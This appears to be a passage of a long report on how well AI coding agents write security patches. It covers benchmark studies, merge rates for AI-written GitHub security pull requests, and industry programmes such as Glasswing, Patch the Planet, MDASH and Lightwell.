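| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
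| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

A project that only reran the original attack would have approved nearly all of Codex's patches, but 39% of those would have failed the fuller tests. The patches that failed usually broke the program's behaviour. Codex's patches failed only the behaviour checks on 22.5% of the vulnerabilities, only the security check on 11.7%, and both on 6.6%. Of the 213 vulnerabilities, 67 were not solved by any agent.

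Newer models did better with the same agent software, OpenHands. The share of vulnerabilities whose patches passed every test rose from 42.3% with GPT-5 to 58.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of this improvement shows up only in the stricter tests, because the share whose patches blocked the original attack was already 96.2%. The three competition systems also ran with current models, but all three solved fewer vulnerabilities than Codex. Any advantage their designs gave them in 2025 no longer keeps them ahead of newer general-purpose agents on this test.

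PatchBench is biased by design towards harder-than-average vulnerabilities, whose crash reports point to the wrong place. Comparing outputs with one reference patch can also penalise a patch that handles an unusual input differently but acceptably. But twenty minutes of fuzzing per vulnerability cannot find every attack, so some patches that passed every test may still be incomplete. The 42% of Claude Code's attack-blocking patches that failed here cannot be compared directly with the 38% that experts rejected in the earlier experiment to judge progress, because the vulnerabilities and the judges were different.

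### When the agent has to find the flaw too

In all these tests, the agent knew that a flaw existed and usually had an attack that demonstrated it. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SecProbe*, tested models without giving them either piece of information. They used AI agents to build 353 small software projects, typically about 1,000 lines long, and to plant several vulnerabilities in each. Each model received a project and a description of what the software was supposed to do, and had to find and repair all the flaws while keeping the software working. Hidden tests then attacked the result, and a model passed only with a perfect score.

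GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai, had the highest pass rate, at 28.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 25% or 26%, depending on the agent software around it. Partial success was common. The unrepaired projects scored 44.5 out of 100 on average, and Kimi K3, the best model by that measure, raised the average to about 76. The strict pass mark is reasonable because an attacker may need only one remaining flaw. But the pass rate combines failures to notice a flaw with failures to repair it, so it is a poor measure of how well these models patch a flaw that somebody has already reported.

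Luo and colleagues also looked for mistakes that their tests had missed. Two AI judges rated one patch for each project, and a security expert examined the 41 on which the judges strongly disagreed. The expert found that 8 of the 100 patches that had passed every test were incomplete. No expert read the patches on which the judges agreed, so the true number could be higher. Still, 8% is much lower than the rejection rates for Claude Code and MultiRetrieval. One likely reason is that the hidden tests covered many ways of attacking each project, typically six, and the agents could not tune their patches to those tests.

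Some flaws can't be demonstrated with a crash. A web application with broken access control runs normally but lets users see or change things they shouldn't. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) examines 2,735 AI-written patches for such flaws, all of which applied cleanly and built. In its analysis, Claude Opus 4.8 put the repair in the wrong place in 1.8% of its patches but got the content of the access rule wrong in 21.8%. To write a correct rule, the model must know who is supposed to have access, and that often depends on decisions the code does not record.

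The most recent OpenAI and Anthropic models in these experiments are GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Both companies have since released more capable models. Given the gains from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest models may well do better, but these experiments don't measure how much better.

### New flaws in ordinary bug fixes

Asking a model to repair a vulnerability signals that security matters, but most bug reports contain no such signal. To study patches written without it, Sajadi and colleagues used SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, each paired with the change that resolved it. They had Llama 3.3 write patches for all 21,294 reports and requests, and GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model, write patches for the 2,294 in the test set. They also used patches from four coding agents for the same test set, which others had already published.

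The researchers ran three security scanners on the files before and after each patch and looked for new warnings. They counted a new warning only if at least two scanners had raised new warnings in the same file. One researcher then read the remaining cases and discarded false alarms. They put the developers' own patches through the same procedure.

| Who wrote the patches | Reports | New vulnerabilities | Reports affected |
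|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | all 21,294 | 135 | 131 |
| Developers | all 21,294 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 | test set | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | test set | 3 | 3 |
| Developers | test set | 2 | 2 |
| OpenHands | test set | 44 | 11 |
| SWE-agent | test set | 4 | 4 |
| AutoCodeRover | test set | 3 | 3 |
| HoneyComb | test set | 2 | 2 |

(Earlier versions of the paper gave other counts, which still circulate.)

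Llama 3.3 added about eleven times as many vulnerabilities as the developers, most often by letting outside input reach a system command. Both rates were low, with Llama 3.3's patches adding a confirmed vulnerability for 0.6% of the reports and the developers' patches for 0.06%. GPT-5.4 nano added 3 vulnerabilities and the developers added 2, a difference too small to be meaningful. Llama 3.3 is now an old model, as are the versions of Claude used in three of the agents.

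Three reports account for 35 of the 44 vulnerabilities from OpenHands. For one of these reports, the agent produced a patch more than 500,000 lines long, which no maintainer would merge. Sajadi and colleagues also had to exclude many warnings about files that the agent had left behind after its own testing. Counting affected reports gives a fairer picture than counting vulnerabilities. For OpenHands, 11 of 2,294 reports, or 0.5%, were affected.

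Like the human defect rate, this comparison favours the developers, because their patches had already passed review. Each agent resolved between 22% and 34% of the reports, so many of the AI-written patches would have failed even a functional test. An insecure patch that doesn't fix the bug is less dangerous, because a maintainer has another reason to reject it.

The elevenfold gap also depends on how the researchers filtered the warnings. Before filtering, the scanners raised almost as many warnings about the developers' patches (1,398) as about Llama 3.3's (1,440). Requiring a second scanner to agree cut these to 17 and 185. One scanner, Semgrep, raised only 9 warnings about the developers' patches but 323 about Llama's, so few developer patches could meet this requirement. The manual check then confirmed around 70% of the remaining warnings in both groups, which suggests that the filter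 was not simply biased against the model. But nobody checked the warnings that only one scanner had raised, and all three scanners can miss flaws that do not match a known pattern, so the counts are minimums for both groups.

### Comparing the failure rates

The studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest, because each percentage is a share of something different.

| Study | What each percentage is a share of | Result |
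|---|---|---|
| 1Password | Attempts at six hard vulnerabilities | 51.6% left the flaw open, 4.5% added a new one |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code patches that had passed all automatic checks | 38% were wrong |
| Shen and colleagues | Vulnerabilities with a misleading crash report, patched by Codex | 18% still open to attack, 29% with damaged behaviour |
| Luo and colleagues | Projects with several hidden flaws, best model | 72% not fully repaired |
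| Sajadi and colleagues | Ordinary bug reports and feature requests, Llama 3.3 | 0.6% gained a new vulnerability |

In the FLAWED study, patches left the original vulnerability open about eleven times as often as they added a new one. If the off-by-one errors in the Copy Fail patches count as new vulnerabilities, the ratio falls to about six to one. For the strongest agents in PatchBench, however, broken program behavior had become a larger problem than unfixed vulnerabilities. FLAWED also found broken behavior in a fifth of its patches.

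New vulnerabilities were much rarer in the SWE-bench study than in FLAWED, partly because the tasks differ. Code that already contains a serious flaw tends to handle untrusted input or manage memory by hand, so a mistake there is more likely to be exploitable than one in an ordinary Python function. The methods also differ, since a warning from two scanners is a stricter condition than a judgement by two AI graders. Both figures are much lower than one CyberScoop cites from the security company Veracode, whose tests found common vulnerabilities in 44% of cases, but those tests covered AI-generated code in general rather than repairs to existing programs.

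The most useful number for deciding whether to merge a patch is the share of bad patches among those that pass the tests, since patches that fail are rejected before that decision. This share was around 40% for Claude Code in 2025 and for the best agents on PatchBench's harder vulnerabilities in 2026. The comparable share for human patches is unknown because the 6% to 12% defect rate covers only merged patches.

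## What happened to AI agents' security fixes on GitHub

Many open-source projects develop their code on GitHub, where anyone can see whether maintainers merged a pull request. Researchers have used these records to study what happens to AI-written fixes in real projects. Nearly all of these researchers use AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests from five coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The dataset ends on 1 August 2025, so every pull request in it predates GPT-5.

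Most studies keep only projects with at least 100 stars, which are bookmarks by GitHub users and a rough measure of popularity. That leaves 33,596 requests from 2,807 projects. Codex opened 21,799 of those requests.

AIDev's creators identified agents by traces such as account names, branch names and co-author lines, which show that an agent was involved but not who wrote the code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, report an audit of 325 merged pull requests. The agent had made substantive changes in 88.9% of them, including 21.8% where the work was mixed, and 6.2% were human work. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) excludes Codex because a "codex" label alone does not show what the agent contributed.

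### Two definitions of a security request

Two studies searched the same 33,596 requests for security work. One found 1,293 and the other 675.

The larger count comes from *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched titles and descriptions for a broad list of words, including "auth", "token", "password" and "compliance", and found 2,598 candidates. Two of the researchers then vetted these by hand and kept the 1,293 requests whose main purpose was to prevent, detect or repair a security problem. These include new security features as well as repairs. Only 506 fix a specific vulnerability, and another 113 update a dependency (outside code that the project uses).

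Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, used search terms more closely tied to flaws, such as "injection", "use after free", "crash" and "race condition". General words such as "fix" counted only near one of these terms. The search found 1,047 candidate pull requests, and an AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read their titles and descriptions and kept 675. A pull request that adds a login system would normally count only in the first study, while a fix for a crash might count only in the second.

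The hand-vetted set is more trustworthy. Rabbi and colleagues had two people label a sample of Gemini's selections, but they report only how well the two agreed, and they give two different values for that agreement. Both searches also miss any fix whose title and description don't mention security.

### Which requests maintainers merged

Despite the different definitions, the merge rates nearly match. Maintainers merged 61.5% of the security pull requests they had decided on in Siddiq and colleagues' set, and 61.8% in Rabbi and colleagues' set. Rabbi and colleagues report 52.4% because they include requests that were still open in the total.

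The same difference affects the figures for fixes of all kinds. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) examined 8,106 pull requests to fix bugs, security-related or not. They report that maintainers merged 65.0%, counting open requests in the total. The middle column below excludes open requests so that it can be compared with the security column.

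| Agent | All fixes: merged, as a share of all requests | All fixes: merged, as a share of decided requests | Security requests: merged, as a share of decided requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 81.6% | 85.2% | 86.6% |
| Cursor | 68.4% | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Code | 57.4% | 72.5% | 58.6% |
| Devin | 42.9% | 44.3% | 52.1% |
| Copilot | 42.4% | 54.2% | 49.6% |
| All five | 65.0% | 71.4% | 61.5% |

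Copilot's 42.4% merge rate looks worse than it is because more than a fifth of its fixes were still waiting for a decision. The overall rates depend heavily on Codex, which opened more than half of the fixes but only about 22% of the security pull requests. Excluding Codex's fixes, maintainers rejected 46.4% of the fixes they decided on.

The mix of agents also weakens one of Siddiq and colleagues' main conclusions, that reviewers are especially strict with AI-written security changes. Maintainers merged 77.3% of the agents' non-security requests, 15.8 percentage points more than of their security requests. For human-written requests in the same projects, the gap was only 4.3 points. But the gap was 5.9 points for Copilot and 3.7 for Devin, and maintainers merged a slightly higher share of security requests than of other requests from Cursor and Codex. Only Claude Code shows a large gap,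 based on 67 security requests. Most of the overall gap therefore seems to arise because Codex, whose requests maintainers usually accept, did comparatively little security work.

Python projects merged 68.3% of the agents' security pull requests, TypeScript projects 56.5% and Rust projects 51.2%. Siddiq and colleagues suggest that stricter review could explain the lower rates. They could also reflect which agents worked in each language. Codex did more of its security work in data and machine-learning projects, which mostly use Python, while three quarters of Devin's security work was in web projects.

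Maintainers merged the agents' vulnerability fixes, which are security patches in the strict sense, least often. They accepted 53.9% of these fixes, compared with 64.6% of new security features and 70.1% of changes to configuration or compliance files. In the same projects, they merged 79.2% of human-written security pull requests.

### Decisions within minutes

The agents' security pull requests took a median of 3.9 hours to be closed or merged, compared with about seven minutes for their other pull requests. The median for security requests was about a day for Devin, 18 hours for Copilot and about four minutes for Codex. Maintainers merged 84% of Codex's vulnerability fixes, typically in under six minutes.

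Nobody can study an unfamiliar vulnerability and its fix in that time. However, developers start Codex themselves and may read its code before they open the pull request, and this reading would not be recorded. The fixes may also have been simple. The median description of a Codex vulnerability fix was 37 words, compared with 356 for Copilot. But some pull requests probably had no review at all. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review.

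### Why maintainers rejected requests

A pull request could be rejected even if the patch was good. Alam and colleagues read 326 fixes that had been closed without merging. In 22.1% of cases, another pull request had already solved the problem, and another 9.2% closed automatically after a period without activity. Failed tests accounted for 18.1%, and wrong or incomplete fixes for 15.3%. Together with build and deployment failures, these technical faults explain about 39% of the rejections.

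Failed tests explain more than half of Codex's rejections in the sample, while inactivity explains more than half of Devin's. Devin's low merge rate is therefore weaker evidence about the quality of its code than it seems.

Rabbi and colleagues sorted all 219 rejected security pull requests in their set into 14 categories by reason for rejection. Maintainers gave no reason for 38.8%, and 12.3% had expired. The most common technical reason, at 10.5%, was that the change introduced bugs or broke an interface that other code relied on. Explicit distrust of AI-written code accounted for 1.8%. None of the categories covers patches that leave the vulnerability open, which was the most common failure in the FLAWED tests. Maintainers may have rejected some patches for this reason without saying so, or recorded it as a bug, but nothing in the study suggests that they often checked for it.

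### New weaknesses in the security requests

Rabbi and colleagues also checked whether the security pull requests introduced new weaknesses. Like Sajadi and colleagues, they scanned the code before and after each change and counted only new warnings, but they used Semgrep alone. Semgrep raised at least one new warning for 104 of the 675 pull requests (15.4%), and 853 in total.

Inefficient regular expressions made up 36.2% of the warnings. These are search patterns that take extremely long on certain inputs, so an attacker can use them to stall a program. The next most common warnings were for command injection (13.0%), where an attacker's text can reach a system command, and path traversal (10.3%), the kind of flaw plexus-utils had.

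The ranking is misleading because a few pull requests produced most of the warnings. Rejected Copilot requests account for 289 of the 306 warnings about regular expressions and 92 of the 110 about command injection, and only 15 of those requests had any warnings. Path traversal was more prominent in the merged code, with at least 57 of the 87 path traversal warnings in requests that maintainers had accepted.

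The paper does not give the total number of merged requests with warnings, but its figures for each agent add up to 51:

| Outcome | Requests | With a new warning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 | 14.4% |
| Rejected | 219 | 29 | 13.2% |
| Still open | 102 | 24 | 23.5% |

Merged requests were thus about as likely to have a Semgrep warning as rejected ones, so maintainers were not judging requests by what Semgrep detects. For Codex, 15 of the 121 merged requests had a warning, and none of the 16 rejected requests did.

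A scanner warning is weaker evidence than a confirmed vulnerability. Rabbi and colleagues used one scanner with its default rules and did not check the warnings by hand. Sajadi and colleagues lost most of their warnings when they required a second scanner to agree, and a similar filter here might leave only a handful of the 51. Rabbi and colleagues also did not compare the agents' security fixes with human-written ones. Because nobody tested whether the patches stopped the intended attacks, the 303 merged requests without a warning could still include many failed fixes.

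### From "merged" to "safe"

Maintainers decide whether to merge a fix. Siddiq and colleagues say that their merge rates measure the risk reviewers perceived, and they leave the question of whether the merged code is secure to future work.

In Rabbi and colleagues' analysis, the strongest predictors of a merge were the project's overall merge rate and how often it had accepted the same requester's earlier requests, neither of which depends on the patch itself. Requests that changed test files had about half the odds of being merged, even though a cautious maintainer should want tests. Rabbi and colleagues suspect that the AI-written tests were poor. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found no clear effect of added tests across all 33,596 requests.

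Nachuma and Zibran chose not to use reverts, where maintainers undo a merged change, as a main measure, because maintainers also undo changes when they redesign or reorganise code. Reverts also miss bad patches that nobody has noticed, which matters more for security. A crash on the login page gets noticed within hours, but an incomplete fix like the first one in plexus-utils can go unnoticed for years. A low revert rate can therefore mean that the patches are good or that nobody has examined them.

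### Following merged code over time

Several studies track what happens to agents' code after the merge, though they cover changes of every kind rather than security fixes alone.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 4.5% of 4,505 merged agent pull requests needed a repair by a later pull request within 30 days. The odds of needing one were 1.62 times those for human-written pull requests in the same projects and period, with a margin of error from 1.10 to 2.39. To identify repairs, they took every later fix to the same file as a candidate and used an AI model to judge whether it corrected the original change. People checked a sample of the repairs the model had confirmed and found that 90% were correctly identified.

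Some of that difference could come from how people use agents, for instance if they merge quickly and correct afterwards. The 30-day window is the larger problem for security, because developers in Li and Paxson's study typically took months to repair an incomplete security patch. Most such repairs would come too late to be counted.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, covered 13 months in 182 projects and traced each added line until someone changed or deleted it. Developers changed agents' code about as often as human code overall, but changed it to fix faults at a 46% higher rate. Agents' contributions also introduced more security weaknesses and vulnerable dependencies when merged, according to automated scanners. Agents' code needed about 6% more maintenance for each additional 10 percentage points of changes that a project merged without review.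 This is consistent with review catching faults, but projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways.

These results depend on the method used. Rahman and colleagues compared the survival of agent and human code from 2,802 merged requests in 88 ways, for example by counting lines or whole requests. Devin's code seemed to be changed sooner than human code under some methods but not others. Code from the other agents, mostly Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. Rahman and colleagues also reran Xia and Miller's design on their own data and again found no overall difference, but whether they found the higher rate of corrections depended on how they classified the reason for each change.

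Survival is a poor measure of security. Developers change sound code to add features, and they leave vulnerable code alone when they don't know about the flaw. The 2017 change behind Copy Fail would count as a success by this measure because it stayed in the kernel for more than eight years. Reverts and later changes can also give conflicting results. *Will It Survive?* (2026) describes a study by Kraishan in which no agent's code needed more follow-up changes than human code within 90 days, yet maintainers reverted Devin's pull requests more often.

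### How closely these projects resemble critical infrastructure

Few of the security pull requests involve the kind of code that infrastructure systems share. Almost half of the 1,293 that Siddiq and colleagues studied were in web projects. Another 216 were in projects written mainly in C, C++, Rust or Go. Subtracting those in Go and Rust leaves at most 57 for C and C++, the usual languages of kernels and cryptographic libraries. The Linux kernel cannot appear in the dataset because it takes patches by email.

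Stars are also a weak guide to a project's importance. A small library used in thousands of industrial products may have fewer stars than a popular demonstration project. Half of AIDev's pull requests are in 22 projects, and more than a quarter are in a single one, though the security requests are spread more evenly. Few of AIDev's requests concern publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. *Who Said CVE?* (2026) counts only 78 mentions of a CVE number in all 33,596 requests.

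Merge rates for infrastructure code could therefore be higher or lower than these. Maintainers of a cryptographic library may reject patches that a small web project would accept. But a memory-handling flaw is harder to judge by reading the code than a missing check on a web form, so the patches those maintainers accept are not necessarily safer.

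## Case reports from programmes that patch widely used software

The GitHub records contain few patches for kernels, cryptographic libraries or industrial software. Several companies now run programmes that search such code for flaws and try to get them fixed. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, AI models found flaws in the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL and open62541, which industrial equipment uses to exchange data.

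Each company publishes a count of the flaws its programme has helped to fix. The counts are hard to compare because different people write and check the patches:

| Programme | Who writes the patch | Who checks before the maintainers do | Who merges it | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing (Anthropic) | Maintainers, sometimes with an AI draft to start from | Outside security firms check some of the bug reports | Maintainers | 629 of 5,087 reported findings patched |
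| Patch the Planet (OpenAI, Trail of Bits) | Trail of Bits engineers using AI, sometimes maintainers | Trail of Bits engineers | Maintainers | 472 of 679 patches merged |
| MDASH pilot (GitHub, Microsoft) | Maintainers, with a proposed solution to start from | Microsoft researchers | Maintainers | 55 of 99 reported flaws fixed |
| Lightwell (IBM, Red Hat) | Red Hat engineers using AI | Staff of the two companies | Red Hat for its customers' versions, maintainers for the original project | Over 400 flaws fixed |

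Google's CodeMender is a more direct case because an AI agent produced all 72 fixes that Google had counted by October 2025. That figure is more than a year old, and it counts contributions but does not measure how well the fixes worked afterwards.

### Glasswing reports far more flaws than maintainers fix

Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026. About 50 partner organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, to search their own software. Little of this work is public, but Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model.

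Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes running totals on a dashboard. Anthropic (2026) describes two ways that findings reach maintainers. In the first, an outside security firm reproduces the problem, judges its severity and writes the report. In the second, Anthropic sends the finding without that check, for instance because the maintainers asked it to. In both cases, the maintainers create and release the fix.

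Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company gives maintainers a candidate patch if its tools have produced one, labels its origin and offers to help turn it into a production-quality fix. The dashboard does not separate fixes that began this way from those that maintainers wrote themselves. Its totals are therefore useful evidence of how quickly projects can repair reported flaws, but they provide almost no evidence of the quality of AI-written patches.

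In May, Anthropic had reported 530 flaws rated high or critical, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. The dashboard's main totals cover flaws of every severity, and Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, preserves a copy of the May figures:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
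| Of these, sent without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The patched share doubled, but the number of reported findings without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Not all of these findings need a patch. Anthropic warns that the unchecked reports may include false positives, and maintainers decide that some real bugs are not worth fixing.

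In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still well within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before details become public. Some projects had probably issued fixes without announcing them. And maintainers were so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, the 90 days had passed for the May reports. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 findings, about 60% would still have had no known patch.

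Anthropic also said in May that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. Glasswing was only six weeks old then, and that figure could include only bugs already patched, so the average for all reported bugs must be considerably longer.

Maintainers will soon have less time to fix flaws before they are made public. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days if the severity is critical or high, and after 45 days otherwise. A maintainer who is making progress can get another 14 days, and Anthropic says it will try to agree on a sustainable pace with each project. Still, a shorter deadline makes it more tempting to accept an attached AI-drafted patch after a quick review.

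Companies that repair their own code move much faster. Anthropic says this is largely because they do not depend on volunteers or coordinated disclosure. Its Claude Security tool scans a customer's code and proposes fixes, and in the tool's first three weeks customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. This figure is closer to a count of AI-written patches than the Glasswing total is, but Anthropic does not report how often the patches failed.

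### Why one critic counts only 217 fixes

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, puts the number of fixed flaws at 217 and calls the result a "staggering failure". It notes that Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes between early September and early November.

*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that maintainers have released fixes for 629 findings, 217 of which are marked "fixed" in a separate public ledger. Both figures come from Anthropic. VulnCheck itself says that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches. The 15 new entries may therefore mainly reflect how slowly Anthropic updates the ledger, and 629 is the better estimate of the number of fixes.

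Neither figure measures whether the fixes work. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts a finding as patched if a patch landed after Anthropic sent the report. An incomplete fix, such as the first one in plexus-utils, therefore counts the same as a correct one.

### Reports that maintainers reject

A false bug report can lead to a bad patch, because a project may change working code to fix a flaw that does not exist. Anthropic's dashboard reports that 94.2% of the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed were real bugs, but those findings are only about 17% of the total. The 94.2% also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

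The developers of curl, a tool for transferring data, had a much worse experience. In May, they received five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos. According to Cornelißen, only one proved to be a vulnerability after hours of checking, and its severity was low. Anthropic later launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends reports to projects without human review. VulnCheck says that curl's developers have since decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity. They have not yet judged the other nine.

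Anthropic's own evidence for the scanner looks far better. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that penetration testers, who attack systems to find weaknesses, assessed 97 serious findings from an early version across 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but already known or reported twice, and one was invalid. The article also quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who said that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

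The two results conflict less than they appear to, because a tester checks whether a bug is real, while curl's developers check whether it lets an attacker do something that curl promises to prevent. A bug can be real without doing so. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic acknowledges that its reports can exaggerate severity or reflect a misunderstanding of a project's security assumptions. A patch based on such a misunderstanding could pass every test and still be wrong for the project.

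### Patch the Planet puts engineers between the AI and the maintainer

OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits, whose system came second in the AI Cyber Challenge, started Patch the Planet in June 2026. A Trail of Bits engineer spends a week on each project, using OpenAI's models to search for flaws and develop patches. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says that engineers manually reviewed every security issue before submitting it, and that maintainers decide which patches to deploy. OpenAI also says the models produce many false positives, even though it sells them.

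In the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects and opened 64 pull requests, of which maintainers merged 37. Many of these had little to do with repairing vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* describes new tests, automatic security scans, clearer confirmation messages and features that maintainers had long wanted, and suggests that the best contributions were not bug or security fixes.

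A clear report can be enough for maintainers who know their code well, and maintainers wrote some of the most serious repairs that week. Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web clients and servers. One flaw could make a cookie valid for more sites after the program saved and reloaded it. Another could cause the library to send login credentials in response to a request from the wrong server. The maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours, seven in a single five-hour period.

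By early November 2026, the programme had grown to 72 codebases. The running tally from Trail of Bits covered 2,055 issues:

| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| No patch written yet | 1,376 |
| Patch written, awaiting a decision | 207 |
| Patch merged | 472 |

About 70% of the 679 patches had been merged, and the rest were still open. The tally has no category for rejected patches, so the 70% is not an acceptance rate. Either maintainers never rejected a patch, or Trail of Bits moved rejected patches to another category or left them out. In the GitHub records, by comparison, maintainers rejected 46% of the agents' vulnerability fixes that they decided on. Patch the Planet's rejection rate should be lower because engineers discuss each project's needs with its maintainers first, but the tally doesn't measure how much lower.

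The tally also does not show who wrote each patch. An engineer may have submitted the model's code unchanged, rewritten it, or used the model only to find the flaw. Only the first two cases would count as AI-generated patches under the broad definition, and they test the model in very different ways.

Two thirds of the issues still had no patch, even though the programme has security engineers whose job includes writing patches. Finding flaws now takes much less effort than repairing them, at least to the standard that Trail of Bits wants to meet. Trail of Bits says that in its first week, AI tools cut weeks of searching to hours, but engineers still had to confirm each finding and write a patch that a maintainer would accept.

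The maintainers' comments on the programme's page are very positive, but the organisers chose which ones to publish. One maintainer says the findings were all correct and came with working patches that "only needed minor tweaks on our side". That is encouraging, but the maintainer still had to understand the patches well enough to correct them.

Trail of Bits has also released two add-ons for coding agents, one that develops patches and one that looks for regressions. Its announcement was titled "Your AI agent fixed the bug, but what else did it change?" PatchBench found that the strongest agents can introduce regressions when they fix bugs.

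Outside criticism of the Patch the Planet patches comes from Mierczuk and colleagues at 1Password, who use two of them as a case study of the limits of AI-generated patching. They argue that their testing software would have helped defenders recognise those limits. If they are right, review by specialist engineers does not catch every weakness. But the critics selected these two patches from hundreds, so the case study cannot show how common such weaknesses are. It also promotes 1Password's own software.

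### The MDASH pilot sends fewer reports

GitHub and its owner Microsoft were more selective in a pilot named after MDASH, Microsoft's AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, say the companies reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects.

商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a trial in which Microsoft and GitHub suggested fixes to open-source maintainers. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each problem was real and worked out a specific solution before anyone contacted the maintainers. They spent about two days per project on these checks.

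By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes were in an official release. The other 41 did not yet protect people who install only official releases. If those fixes were already visible in a project's public code, attackers could study them before their release, as they could with Copy Fail.

In the pilot, 56% of flaws were fixed, compared with 12% in Glasswing. Better reports are one plausible reason. An ImageMagick maintainer told the pilot's organisers that it used to take 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a security report, and that reports with a checked solution made the work much faster. A lighter load is a less likely explanation, since the pilot sent each project an average of 16 or 17 reports and Glasswing sent seven or eight.

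However, the six projects were not typical. They included Netty, a Java networking library, and ImageMagick, which converts images, and all six had received money from a GitHub fund for open-source security. Many of the 680 projects in Glasswing probably have less support. The pilot's reports also differed from Glasswing's in several other ways, so we can't tell from the pilot how much the proposed solutions helped. Maintainers made the fixes, so the 55 successes do not show that 55 AI-written patches were correct.

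In July, Microsoft reported that MDASH scored 95.95% on CyberGym, a benchmark built from known vulnerabilities. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Says New Cybersecurity AI Model Helps MDASH Score 95.95%* (2026), CyberGym checks whether an agent can produce a working proof of concept from a description and the vulnerable code. Because the benchmark does not test patches, the score does not show that AI-generated patches are safe to merge.

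### Lightwell delivers patches directly to banks

All the programmes above depend on the original project's maintainers to merge a fix. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat run a programme called Lightwell that also supplies patched versions directly to paying customers. Lightwell's early adopters include Bank of America, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa, so it is the clearest example here of AI-assisted patching for critical infrastructure.

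Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* describes how Lightwell works. A customer reports a vulnerability in the exact version of a library it uses. Red Hat assesses the problem, develops a patch for that version, and coordinates with the original project so that the fix is technically acceptable there. Red Hat then builds and signs the corrected package, which the customer installs.

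IBM and Red Hat say they have fixed more than 400 previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used Java libraries. The companies use AI in this work, but people test and validate AI-generated patches before any customer receives them, according to ITPro's *IBM and Red Hat report hundreds of open source fixes*. The companies also contribute their fixes to the original projects, but they do not say how many of the patches an AI wrote or how many the projects merged.

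This arrangement helps a bank that cannot move to a library's newest version without risking an outage. Red Hat has also adapted security patches to older versions for over two decades, and it has a commercial reason to avoid breaking its customers' systems. But the adapted patch may differ from the one in the original project, so tests and reviews of one do not fully cover the other. The digital signature lets a bank confirm who built the package, but not whether the patch closes the flaw.

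### Patches that need a second fix

These counts do not show how many merged patches later had to be corrected, which is the number a maintainer would most want. If Patch the Planet's 472 merged patches were all security fixes and failed only as often as human-written ones, at 6% to 12%, about 28 to 57 of them would eventually need a correction.

Most of those corrections might not have happened yet, because incomplete human patches typically got a second fix after about six months, and Patch the Planet was less than five months old at the November tally. New errors that break software tend to surface sooner, so the programme should already know about many of the regressions its patches caused, but its tally doesn't include a count of them.

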